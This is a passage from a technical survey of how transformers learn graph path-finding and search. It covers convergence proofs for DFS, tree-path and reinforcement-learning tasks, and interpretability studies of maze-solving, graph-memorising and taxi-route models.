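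The exponent is less than 1 because of the start node. The backtracking head gives some weight to moves unrelated to the current node. These contributions cancel for every node except the start, because the trace begins there without a move into it. The remainder lowers the start node's score by about (1/N) log t, and training doesn't correct this because the training moves never return to the start. If the start is the stack parent, its score therefore grows only like ((N−1)/N) log t. For 16 nodes the exponent is 0.9375, so halving this part of the loss takes about 2.1 times as much training instead of twice as much.

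Ma and Sojoudi tested the trained model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs with 16 nodes, including graphs with cycles. In the eight-number version of the model, the loss fell with exponents of 1.000 for forward moves, 1.000 for returns to other parents and 0.9375 for returns to the start. The model eventually chose a valid move in every state, but some kinds of move took far longer to learn:

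| Correct next move | States | Training steps until all are right |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the stack parent | 24,610 | about 100 |
| Go forward, no edge back to the parent | 34,090 | about 800 |
| Go forward, with an edge back to the parent | 5,625 | about 360,000 |

If the current node has an edge back to its stack parent, the parent is also a visited child, and both heads add to the parent's score. The forward head subtracts most of its own contribution because of the earlier visit, but about 5 remains. The training graph has no such edges, so the model gets these states right only once the penalty for visited nodes is larger than B. A model with 91% accuracy early in training can therefore still fail on a whole class of graph structure.

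If all entries in the starting weights are equal, the backtracking head starts exactly where its output switches on, and under a common software convention it receives no gradient there. Ma and Sojoudi avoid this by making the diagonals of two matrices slightly larger, though in practice rounding errors were enough to activate the head. The exact average over relabellings was also unnecessary. With 128 random relabellings per step, the weights left the two-number form early in training but later returned to within 0.06% of it.

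### Writing a tree path from the goal

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* replaces the search trace with a path that starts at the goal. Each input token represents a whole edge, with the parent in one part of its vector and the child in another, so one layer is enough. The training graphs are perfect binary trees, all of depth m, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The goal is at the bottom level. All trainable weights start at zero, and the attention uses the usual exponential.

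The simpler task is to write the path from the goal to the root. One head finds the edge whose child is the current node and copies the parent from that edge. Only one matrix is trainable. The proof shows that, with the node vectors as axes, the matrix's diagonal entries keep growing while the others stay small, so each node's query comes to match only its own label. The training loss falls to ε in at most on the order of (mS/(ηε)) · log(Nm/ε) steps, where S is the number of available labels, N the number of nodes in a training tree and η the learning rate.

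For the path from root to goal, the model first writes the path upwards and then reverses it. Each written step contains a pair of nodes and a marker for the current phase, "up" or "down". On the ten-node example, the steps are:

- up: (7, 2), (2, 8), (8, 4)
- down: (4, 8), (8, 2), (2, 7)

The path head selects the pair, and the other head selects the marker. Suppose the current node is 8. Two pairs end in 8: the edge (4, 8) from the input and the pair (2, 8), which the model wrote in the upward phase. During that phase, the path head selects (4, 8) and writes it in reverse as (8, 4). During the downward phase, it selects (2, 8) and writes (8, 2).

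The model detects the turning point from a special entry in the prompt, which contains the root and a blank in place of a parent. When the current node is the root, the marker head attends to this entry and copies its marker, "down". The path head has learned to avoid the blank, so it reverses the last pair the model wrote, from (8, 4) to (4, 8).

The proof shows that gradient descent finds these attention patterns, although part of the division of labour between the heads comes from the design. The fixed value matrices restrict one head to outputting node labels and the other to outputting the marker, while training determines where each head attends. The bound on the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows like 1/ε^(3/2), ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/ε for the upward path alone. Reducing the target loss by a factor of 100 therefore raises the bound by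 a factor of about 1,000 instead of 100.

Both tasks come with a guarantee for unseen trees of other shapes. For the upward path, if the test tree has Ñ nodes and a path of m̃ edges, and ε is small enough for that tree, the test loss is at most:

4 · max{1, ((Ñ + m̃ − 1)/(N + m − 2))²} · (m̃/m) · ε

Suppose a model is trained on 31-node trees of depth 4, with labels drawn from 100 possibilities. On a single chain of 100 nodes, the path has 99 edges and the bound is 3,564ε. The guarantee still holds for this much longer path, but it is useful only if the training loss is far smaller.

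In experiments, the training trees had depth 4 for the upward task and depth 3 for the two-phase task. The test set contained 1,024 random trees of various sizes, whose nodes had zero to three children. Test loss approached zero on both tasks, and the weights moved towards the predicted patterns.

### Reward for the final answer alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies training without correct traces that show the model what to write at every step. The graph consists of two separate chains of n nodes each, and the prompt ends with a start node on one of them. The model writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the end of the chain containing the start node, and 0 otherwise.

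The reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct weights that make the model move back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily many steps and still receive almost the full reward. Training could in principle settle on such a solution.

Their simplified model has one layer, no exponential in its attention, and one token for each edge. They fix the value matrix and train only the attention matrix, which symmetry between labels again reduces to a few numbers. Let α be the attention to the edge that leaves the current node, β the attention to the edge that enters it, and γ the attention to any other edge. Away from the ends of the chains, the next node gets a score of α + γ, the previous node gets β + γ, and any other node gets 2γ. The model traverses a chain node by node if training raises α far enough above β and γ.

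Whether the reward pushes α upwards depends on the distance to the end. Before training, the model often jumps to a node elsewhere in the graph. After a jump that changes its distance to the end by two or more, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of at least one such jump, and S̄ is the probability of success without one, the expected reward is:

(1 − h) · S̄ + h/2

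Suppose that each step has a 20% chance of such a jump. A model that starts three steps from the end has about a 51% chance of arriving without jumping, so a small improvement in its steps noticeably raises the reward. From 50 steps away, the chance is at most 0.0014%. The reward is then almost exactly one half, and a small change in the weights has almost no effect on it. Backward steps lengthen the walk and add opportunities to jump, which helps explain why training also removes them.

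Two theorems make this precise. The positive result covers training sets in which a share c of the examples start within s steps of the end, for a constant s, and all the others start more than about a·n steps away, for some fixed fraction a. There is then a training time of order n²/(cε²) at which every written step is a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, from any start node. The negative result covers training sets in which every example starts more than about a·n steps from the end. The model's output distribution then stays within ε of its initial distribution until training time is at least ε² · e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant.

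With n = 100, s = 3 and a = 0.5, the positive theorem allows 20% of examples to start at most three steps from the end and 80% to start more than 50 steps away, but it does not allow any to start 20 steps away. Ran-Milo and colleagues think the excluded middle distances are an artefact of the proof, because training on all distances also worked in their experiments. The theorem also allows c = 1, where all examples are easy.

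The theorem also assumes that the model already prefers forward to backward steps by a margin that doesn't shrink as n grows. An untrained model that chooses evenly among the nodes of two 100-node chains would pick the correct next node only about once in 200 attempts. The theorem therefore describes how reward strengthens an existing tendency, but doesn't explain where that tendency comes from on long chains.

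Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several assumptions at once in their experiments, training the attention and value matrices together, from tiny random weights and with sampled outputs. When starts at every distance from the end were equally common, models reached 100% accuracy for n = 4 and n = 8, and 99.3% for n = 12, where they solved 94.2% of test examples by direct traversal. A model trained only on starts at most four steps from the end solved every test example by traversal, including starts 11 steps away. On chains this short, a random model has a fair chance of choosing the right step by luck, so these results are weak evidence about training from scratch on long chains.

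Ran-Milo and colleagues also tried the idea on language models with three billion parameters. Each problem was a shuffled list of 15 equations whose variables equal 0 or 1, with one value to find, so guessing gives about 50%. Difficulty depended on the longest chain of equations leading to the answer, and the reward on the final answer and its format. Accuracy on the hardest problems was:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
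|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest (level 15) | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Levels 1 to 15, evenly mixed | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Levels 1 to 10, evenly mixed | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Variety alone does not explain the difference. Qwen reached 96.8% when trained on levels 5, 10 and 15, but stayed at 52.9% when trained on levels 13, 14 and 15. Both mixtures had three levels and the same share of the hardest problems. However, training only on very easy problems failed to carry over to the hardest ones, which the theorem for chains would not predict. The language model results therefore support the practical advice to mix in easy problems more strongly than they support the exact mechanism in the proof.

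### Learning to search a hidden tree

On two chains, every node has at most one outgoing edge, so the model never has to recover from a wrong branch. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds branching and leaves the edge list out of the prompt. The model moves through a tree in which each internal node has k children. At every step it receives only the current node's label and whether the node is internal, a failed leaf or the goal. It can move to the parent or to one of the k children. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Repeating a choice at the same node, or making an impossible move, ends the attempt without a reward.

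The model has two attention heads, which read the history of moves:

- The action head finds earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the children already tried there.
- The outcome head raises the score for going up at a failed leaf and lowers it at an internal node.

Together, the outcome head and the action head produce a depth-first search that chooses at random among untried children. The difficult case is an internal node whose children have all failed. The outcome head still penalizes going up, so the action head has to penalize every child even more. Its attention weights sum to 1, so the penalty on each child shrinks as the number of children grows.

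An example with three children shows the problem. Suppose that the action head's full penalty is 60, and that at internal nodes the outcome head subtracts 10 from going up and adds 3.3 to each child. The approximate scores are:

| Children already tried | Each tried child | Each untried child | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −56.7 | 3.3 | −10 |
| 2 | −26.7 | 3.3 | −10 |
| 3 | −16.7 | none left | −10 |

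The model correctly goes up in the last row. With a penalty of only 30, each child already tried in that row would score −6.7, so the model would repeat a failed choice. The weaker penalty would still work in the first two rows.

Trees of depth 1 never require the last row, because their only internal node is the root and the goal is always among its children. Yang and colleagues prove that training on these trees brings the success rate on them arbitrarily close to 100%, while the success rate on trees of depth l is still at most of order 1/k^(l−1). The model can search the leaves below one node but can't reliably leave that node if none of them is the goal, so it has to pick the correct branch on the first attempt at every higher level.

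The model learns the missing skill in a second stage of training, on trees of depth 2. Yang and colleagues freeze the other weights and train only the matrix that turns past actions into penalties. After on the order of k^L/(ηε^1.1) further steps, where η is again the learning rate, the model finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any goal and any tree up to depth L in which each node has k children or none. L can be much greater than 2, but one has to choose it in advance, because the required accuracy on depth-2 trees and the training time both depend on it.

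The proof also gives the order in which skills appear in the first stage. The model first learns to go up at failed leaves and down at the root, and only later to avoid children it has already tried. The proof assumes that training starts from zero weights and that k is large, but the experiments used k = 3. Yang and colleagues trained the model on trees of depths 1 and 2, which have at most 13 nodes, and tested it on trees up to depth 4, which can have 121. The results broadly agreed with the theory, although the second stage of training in the experiments also updated the action head's attention matrix to speed up learning.

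When some branches are more likely to contain the goal and the reward shrinks with every move, the optimal policy is ranked depth-first search (DFS), which tries the most likely branches first. Yang and colleagues prove this, and also that their network can carry out the search. Their evidence that training finds this policy is only experimental.

### New graphs, longer paths and larger graphs

All of these results go beyond the training examples, but in different directions:

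| Task | Training graphs | Graphs with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| DFS traces | One graph with N nodes, under all relabellings | Every directed graph with N nodes |
| Tree paths | Perfect binary trees of one depth | Trees of other shapes, sizes and path lengths, within the same S labels |
| Two chains | Chains of n nodes, with enough starts near the end | Chains of n nodes, with any start |
| Hidden tree | Perfect k-ary trees of depths 1 and 2 | Full k-ary trees up to a chosen depth L |

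The DFS theorem covers the widest range of graph structures. Training on one graph without cycles leads to correct moves on graphs with any pattern of edges. Traces can also be longer than in training. The 16-node experiment trained on 18 moves, while a search of 16 nodes can take 30. The theorem also covers smaller graphs, since some of the N nodes may have no edges. But it does not cover adding a seventeenth node to the 16-node experiment, because the new label would need new rows and columns in every matrix.

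For two chains, the distance grows but the size of the graph does not. The results for trees do cover graphs larger than those in training. Each training tree uses a random selection from a bigger set of labels, so the model trains on every label even though no single tree contains them all. The test graph's size is still limited by that set. Written steps remove a different limit, on models that must answer at once. In the connectivity analysis of Ye and colleagues, such a model with L layers can handle only graphs of diameter up to 3^L.

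### Assumptions that ordinary training breaks

The simplifications differ from one analysis to the next:

| Task | Attention | Fixed in advance | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS traces | No exponential | The whole first layer, and what the second layer copies | Tiny, with two slightly larger diagonals |
| Tree paths | Exponential | What each head can output | Zero |
| Two chains | No exponential | What each edge token passes on | Symmetric, with a preference for forward steps |
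| Hidden tree | Exponential | Which parts of the history each head reads | Zero |

An ordinary transformer breaks most of these conditions. All its layers are trained together from random weights, and it usually contains feed-forward networks, which could solve part of the task in another way. It often has far more labels than numbers in each vector, so it can't give every label a separate direction, as the proofs for DFS and trees require. Its training data don't normally include every relabelling of a graph, and they don't normally switch from depth 1 to depth 2 once the model reaches a chosen success rate.

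The experiments suggest that some of these differences matter little. Sampled relabellings worked nearly as well as the full average, and the two-chain model learned without a fixed value matrix. The curriculum for hidden trees seems to matter more, because the theorem shows that stopping after depth 1 leaves the search incomplete.

These tasks also avoid the hardest decision in a path-star graph, which is choosing the correct first step from the start node. In DFS, any unvisited child is a valid next step, a path written backwards from the goal has only one possible parent at each step, and a node in a chain has only one next node. None of the theorems covers a model that must choose the first step without first writing out a search. Brinkmann and colleagues found a trained six-layer model that internally traces a tree path backwards from the goal, but these proofs don't explain how training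 produces that ability.

Even for edge lookup, none of the proofs shows a network learning to connect the two ends of an edge when they are separate tokens. Ma and Sojoudi freeze the layer that makes this connection, and the other three models receive each edge or move as a single token.

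## How trained networks find the next edge

The hand-built edge lookup joins the two ends of each edge, then matches them against the current node. Researchers have examined the internals of networks trained with every layer starting from random weights to see whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

Some of the evidence on how trained networks find the next edge is correlational. It comes from attention maps, which show how much weight a head gives each token, and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact, such as whether two nodes share an edge, from the network's internal vectors. A network can contain such a fact without using it. Causal tests change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another input, and ablation removes a component.

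### Mazes in the prompt

The early studies used mazes on a square grid. Each square is a node, and each opening between neighbouring squares is an edge that runs both ways. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers to read a shuffled list of openings, followed by the start and the goal, and to write the shortest path square by square.

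They focused on two models. The smaller had 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters and trained only on mazes without forks. The larger had 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters and trained on mazes with many forks. On 6 × 6 mazes with forks, the larger model wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. Given the correct path so far, it predicted a randomly chosen square along the path with 99.2% accuracy, but the first step with only 86.7%. It reached the goal in 99.2% of its paths, but only 84.0% obeyed the walls, so at least 15% of its paths reached the goal using a move the maze does not allow.

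In the smaller model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each attention head's output raised the score of the correct next square, which led them to several heads in the last layer. One attended to recent occurrences of the current square. Another, which they called an adjacency head, put nearly all its attention on squares one step away through an opening and very little on adjacent squares behind a wall. In a maze without forks, a square has at most two neighbours connected by openings, and the path has just come from one of them, so the other is the next square.

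In the larger model, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from the single vector at the token that begins the path, and they worked best at layer 2. From about that layer on, the network increasingly favored squares behind an opening over squares behind a wall. During training, the probes' accuracy rose most when the model's own accuracy did.

These findings don't show a single mechanism. The adjacency head is in the smaller model, where the probes detected no clear map, and some other models solved mazes well without a map that probes could detect. All the evidence is correlational because Ivanitskiy and colleagues left ablations to future work.

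A year later, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran causal tests in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They examined two models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. One learned a separate vector for every position in the prompt and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other used rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two positions into the attention scores, and solved 94.3%.

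Each opening takes four tokens in the prompt: a square, a connector, the other square and a semicolon. In some first-layer heads, each semicolon attends to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two squares. All four first-layer heads of the rotary model do this, as do three of the eight in the other model. Spies and colleagues call these heads connectivity heads.

In the model with learned positions, these heads divide the grid like a chessboard, with one favouring the "white" squares and the other two mostly favouring the "black" ones. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so the heads together collect both ends of an opening. The flaw in this pattern is that after about the hundredth token, the semicolons attend five and seven places back, to the squares of the previous opening.

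To find out what the semicolons store, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In the rotary model, a single feature marked each possible opening. The other model used two, one specific to the opening and one that it shared among all semicolons. Two causal tests followed:

- For each opening, they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without that opening. The features for the opening responded to the heads that the attention maps had picked out, with the same division of the grid between heads.
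- They switched individual features on or off at every semicolon, in 200 mazes per opening. In one maze, switching on the feature for an opening between squares (1,2) and (1,3) made the rotary model write a path through the wall that stood there.

Switching a feature on generally worked better than switching one off. In the model with learned positions, switching features on changed the path as intended in 35% of cases, while switching them off never did. The switch-off result is weak evidence about the features, because that test required prompts with more openings than the model had seen in training, and the model could not solve such mazes even without the intervention. An extra opening in the prompt would have made the model fail, but adding one internally by switching on a feature sometimes worked, so part of the model's difficulty is in reading a longer list rather than in planning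 with more edges.

The two tests establish that early heads write the edges into single positions and that later layers use them. They don't identify which later heads read the edges, so the evidence for the role of adjacency heads is still correlational. Mazes are also a favourable case, because a 7 × 7 grid has only 84 possible openings, few enough for a network to give each its own feature. A graph with 100 random node labels has 9,900 possible directed edges, so a small network would probably have to store each edge's two labels separately.

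### Merging the two ends of an edge

Researchers have since used circuit tracing to find a similar step in networks that read general graphs. Two 2025 papers, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (Dai, Lo and colleagues) and *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues), trained five-layer transformers with vectors of 96 numbers. With the usual proportions, such a model has a little over half a million parameters, not counting the token vectors. The *GraphGhost* model had 12 attention heads per layer. It was trained on cases drawn from ten-node graphs and reached 98% accuracy on test examples.

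The method works as follows:

1. For each layer, train a transcoder, which imitates the layer's feed-forward network but uses only a few active features at a time.
2. Put the transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the score of the predicted token.
4. Keep the strongest contributions and draw them as a diagram that leads from the prompt to the prediction.

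In one example, the model has to go from node 4 to node 7, and the correct path is 4 → 5 → 7. (This is a different graph from the ten-node example, despite the shared labels.) Before the model writes 5, the third layer merges nodes 4 and 5 into one position. The final position then receives a signal that this edge exists, and the model predicts 5. Dai, Lo and colleagues found that their network also merged the edge from 5 to 7. On a path with two edges, these two merges are enough to pick the right first step, since 5 is both a child of the start and a parent of the goal.

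The layer at which the network detects relevant edges depends on how many edges the graph has. At a density of 0.4, the network detected many of them in the first two layers, but at 0.6 it relied more on the third. In a related task, where nodes also carry attributes, 222 of 264 edge merges happened at layer 3. About 94% of the tokens the tracer extracted at that layer were relevant evidence for the prediction.

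An attribution diagram is better evidence than an attention map because it traces contributions through to the output. But it describes a network with substitute parts, and neither paper reports removing the merged edge from the path-finding model to see whether it stops predicting 5. *GraphGhost* reports such tests only on larger language models and other tasks, such as arithmetic word problems. The evidence for token merging in the small path-finding model is therefore still correlational.

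The networks also remembered edges from training. In one experiment by Dai, Lo and colleagues, every prompt showed part of the same ten-node graph, with 40% or 60% of its edges missing. The model first memorised the whole graph, and early in training it could find every path without an edge list. It learned more slowly to use only the edges in the prompt. With a 50-node graph, the model's paths were valid more often in the full graph than in the part shown, so some errors came from remembered edges that were missing from the prompt. A high score on prompts with an edge list therefore does not guarantee that the network uses the list, unless the labels change from one prompt to the next.

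### When there is no edge list to search

If every example uses the same graph, the prompt doesn't need to list its edges. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through one fixed directed graph. Each training example gives the start, the goal and then a path, such as "4 7 4 8 2 7". At test time, the model receives a new start-goal pair and has to write the path from memory.

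An ideal procedure for this task needs two tables:

- The adjacency table A has a 1 in row i, column k if an edge leads from i to k.
- The reachability table R has a 1 in row t, column k if node k can reach the goal t.

From node i, any k with a 1 in both row i of A and row t of R is a good next node. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can carry out this procedure with any desired reliability, if the length of its vectors grows in proportion to the number of nodes. For their analysis of training, they simplify the network until the score of a candidate k is a sum of two stored numbers:

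score(k) = W_M(current node, k) + W_V(goal, k)

The first number comes from the feed-forward part and serves as A, while the second comes from attention to the goal and serves as R.

This differs from looking up an edge in the prompt. Suppose that two networks have both just written 8 on the way to 7, and both must now write 2:

| Stage | Edge list in the prompt | Graph in the weights |
|---|---|---|
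| Where the edge is | An early head has gathered 8 and 2 at one position in the prompt | Training has made the entry for 8 and 2 in W_M large |
| What the current node does | 8 matches the position that contains it as a source | 8 selects its own row of W_M |
| What attention copies | The other end of the edge, 2 | The goal, 7, which selects a row of W_V |
| Why 2 wins | It is the label that attention copied | It scores well in both rows |
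| If the labels change | The same weights work with the new list | The network has to learn the graph again |

The middle column follows the idealised two-layer lookup. Trained maze models carry out the first stage of this lookup, but they gather the edge at a separator rather than at the second node.

Wang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to see whether they would come close to the right-hand column. The graphs had 100 to 500 nodes, the vectors had 120 numbers, and the networks ranged from one layer with one head to six layers with six heads. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, and adding layers or heads helped little. In one-layer models on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, almost all attention went to the goal. Wang and colleagues then combined the trained weights to recover the two tables. For 100 nodes, the large entries in the first table matched the graph's edges.

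They recovered these tables by reading the weights, without patching or ablation. When a model has a single layer that attends almost entirely to one token, this method captures nearly the whole computation. It is less informative about the six-layer models, where later layers could process the information further.

The second table has gaps. Training records that k can reach t only if some path to t passes through k after its start. Suppose that training on the ten-node example includes the path 8 → 2 → 7 and the three edges out of 4, each as a path of its own, but no path from 4 to 7. When the model later has to go from 4 to 7, its candidates look like this:

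| Candidate after 4 | Edge from 4 in training? | On the way to 7 in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | no, only as a start |
| 5 and 9 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes |

No candidate has support from both tables. The correct node, 8, has no advantage over 5 and 9, and the model might jump straight to 2. The stored tables contain no operation that joins 4 → 8 to 8 → 2 → 7, though a person could do this easily.

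Training doesn't fill the gap by itself either. Wang and colleagues prove that if a goal appears in training and node k never comes next on the way to it, the gradient for the W_V entry linking that goal to k is always positive. Each training step therefore lowers the entry, just as it would for a node that can't reach the goal. In the trained networks, the entries for reachable but unobserved pairs were about as low as those for unreachable pairs. Accuracy was also much lower in most settings when the path required joining several pieces from training, even with six layers and six heads.

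Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of knowledge by training the simplified network on paths from a ten-node graph. They compared training on single edges only, on single edges plus 20% of the longer paths, and on all paths. The network learned the adjacency table in all three cases, but its reachability table contained only what the training paths had shown. After training on single edges only, it had learned every edge but almost nothing about which nodes could be reached from which.

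### Stitching known pieces together

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, obtained a more encouraging result on a similar task. Their two-layer transformers also memorised one directed graph without cycles, and had to output whether a path leads from a start node to a goal node. One model gave its answer directly, while another wrote out a path first.

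Writing the path improved accuracy. The gain was larger in graphs whose nodes are arranged in layers, where start and goal can lie far apart, than in ordinary random graphs. It was also larger when the training paths were shorter than the test paths. The model handled the longer distances by joining sections of different training paths, which Khona and colleagues call stitching.

This looks like what the networks in ALPINE failed to do, but Wang and colleagues required a valid path, while Khona and colleagues scored the final yes or no. In a graph with many edges between successive layers, an unguided first step often leaves the goal reachable, and the model can start moving toward the goal once it comes within the range of its training paths. In a path-star graph, one wrong step makes the goal unreachable. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it.

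Khona and colleagues also tracked two kinds of error during training. In a misstep, the model uses an edge that doesn't exist, and in a planning failure, its path ends at the wrong node. The model learned to avoid missteps first, and planning failures began to fall only at around the 200th training step. The error curves are averages over three runs.

To find the mechanism, they reduced the model to one attention head with no feed-forward network. Its attention went mainly to the current node and the goal. They then discarded everything else and chose the next node by a simple rule:

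1. Take the value vectors of the current node and the goal, and add them.
2. Compute the inner product of this sum with the token vector of every node.
3. Write the node with the largest result.

On 500 start-goal pairs held out of training, the rule reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the full one-layer model. On 2,000 pairs, more than 75% of its paths were identical to the model's. These results are stronger evidence than the attention map because they show that the two vectors are enough to reproduce the behaviour. They do not show that the two-layer models work the same way.

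As in ALPINE, the rule is a sum of one term for the current node and one for the goal, but here the goal term behaves like a distance rather than a yes-or-no entry. A node's inner product with the goal's value vector tends to be larger the closer the node is to the goal. This can guide the model between nodes that never occurred together in training, and it would also explain why the model's paths were shorter on average than those in the graph.

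In another set of experiments, the prompt supplied part of the graph. The model memorised several small graphs, and each prompt contained example paths that showed how those graphs were linked in that case. The model could follow these links in orders not seen in training, but only for chains no longer than the longest in the training data. If the prompt contained two routes through different graphs, the model usually took the one that came first.

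### Arms as clusters

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to memorise path-star graphs. The models found the right first step even on unseen paths, apparently because the vectors for tokens on the same arm lay close together.

This is surprising if the model's memory works like a table of edges. The model would then have to trace the whole arm back from the goal before writing anything, which takes ten lookups on some paths. When the training loss covers only the first step, the model gets no credit for a partly correct chain of lookups, and the time needed to find the right chain by chance should grow exponentially with the chain's length.

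Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways of storing edges. If Φ(u) is the vector for node u, the score of v after u can take either of these forms:

- associative memory: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the vectors are arbitrary and the matrix W contains the edges
- geometric memory: Φ(u) · Φ(v), where the positions of the vectors themselves reflect the graph

In associative memory, the score is high only for direct neighbours, but in geometric memory it also reflects closeness over several edges, so one comparison with the goal's vector replaces ten lookups.

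A network can learn about distant nodes from single edges because the powers of the adjacency table A contain that information. Multiplying A by itself many times makes its strongest eigenvectors, the directions that A stretches most, dominate the result. A network that stores mainly these directions therefore also stores information about distant nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in a much simpler two-layer model. They conjecture that transformers do the same less cleanly, with some associative memory mixed in.

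The closeness of the vectors is correlational evidence, but two training experiments strengthen the case. A model trained only on single edges developed the same clusters, and after further training on the first step alone, it did well on unseen paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token vectors so that no clusters could form, models failed to learn the composed lookup. Because freezing alters training rather than a finished network, this result supports the claim that the arrangement matters for learning but doesn't show how the trained model uses it.

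It is an open question why training produces the geometric arrangement rather than an associative memory. On very small graphs, associative memory formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The same networks could store all the edges when their vectors were frozen, so they had room for a table.

These models find the first node on an unseen arm even though, in ALPINE's terms, reaching the goal from that node was not observed in training. ALPINE's proof gives each node a separate, fixed vector, so the vectors cannot form clusters. This can't fully explain the difference, because the trained ALPINE networks could adjust their vectors and still failed. The training data also differed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to include every edge in both directions to succeed on large graphs, while the ALPINE networks were trained only on forward paths. Neither paper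 isolates the cause of the different results.

### A street map inside a taxi-route model

The most detailed causal evidence about a memorised graph comes from a much larger network. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, such as "N NW NE", the model predicts the next turn. The best model made a legal turn 99% of the time. But the map they drew from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model had not recovered the street layout.

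In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the same model and found a largely accurate map. The network has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and roughly 1.5 billion parameters. It trained on random walks over a graph of more than 4,500 intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues computed a direction to represent each intersection by averaging the network's internal vectors over visits to it and subtracting the overall average. Using the directions from layer 18, they identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

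This only shows that the information is there, so they tested whether the model uses it. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the vector at layer 11 and added the direction for the second. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right at the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of cases when the edit used a random intersection.

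The evidence for streets is good but less complete. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A linear probe recovered 89.2% of such connections at intersections outside its training set.

To choose a turn, the model combines two signals:

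- The direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves and lowers those of illegal ones.
- A "goal compass" raises the scores of moves that lead towards the destination.

When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi followed it over 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, the moves stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant goals. These results causally support the same division between current node and goal that the smaller models suggest. However, the compass depends on the layout of a real city, and a graph with random labels has no compass directions.

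Unlike the other models, the taxi model also has to work out its position, because its prompt contains turns instead of nodes. It carries an estimate of its position forward from earlier tokens, and this estimate is the source of many errors. The directions for all intersections are crowded into a small part of the available space, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. If the signal for the true position weakens, the direction for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at its true position.

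Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The others occur mostly in situations that training rarely covered. The routes behind the strange map joined places typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Of these routes, 8.5% contained an illegal move. Even so, the position could be read with 99% accuracy overall.

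Another of the earlier tests compared two routes to the same intersection, which should allow the same continuations. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed, although the network had the correct intersection in every case. The errors arose later, during long and unusual continuations.

Adding the direction for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a test that repeatedly forced the taxi off course, it raised success from 63.1% to 71.9%. Position errors therefore explain many of the failures, but more than a quarter of the forced detours still failed.

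The map also depends heavily on the training routes. Vafa and colleagues had trained other models on shortest routes and on shortest routes with some noise, and these contained far less of it:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered by the probe | Test routes without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
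| Noisy shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The model for noisy shortest routes was the same size as the random-walk model, while the one for shortest routes was smaller, with 12 layers. Both shortest-route models had learned which direction the destination was in, but not most of the streets that lead there.

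## Search carried out inside the network before a step is written

Edge lookup can't determine the first step in the ten-node example, because the pairs "4 8", "4 5" and "4 9" all match the current node. To choose 8 without guessing, the model has to connect it to the goal, 7, through 2. A model that writes only the path must do this before it writes the first node after 4, so any search takes place in its layers. The output 4 8 2 7 is the same whether the model traced the route or guessed one of the three arms.

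Researchers have to examine the network's internal vectors to find the search. They have done this in detail for three small models trained on different kinds of graph, and each model appears to use a different method.

### Climbing from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained their six-layer model on 150,000 binary trees of 16 nodes. The path always leads from the root to a leaf, a node without children. The model wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Memorization can't explain this result, because the training set contained a tiny fraction of all possible trees.

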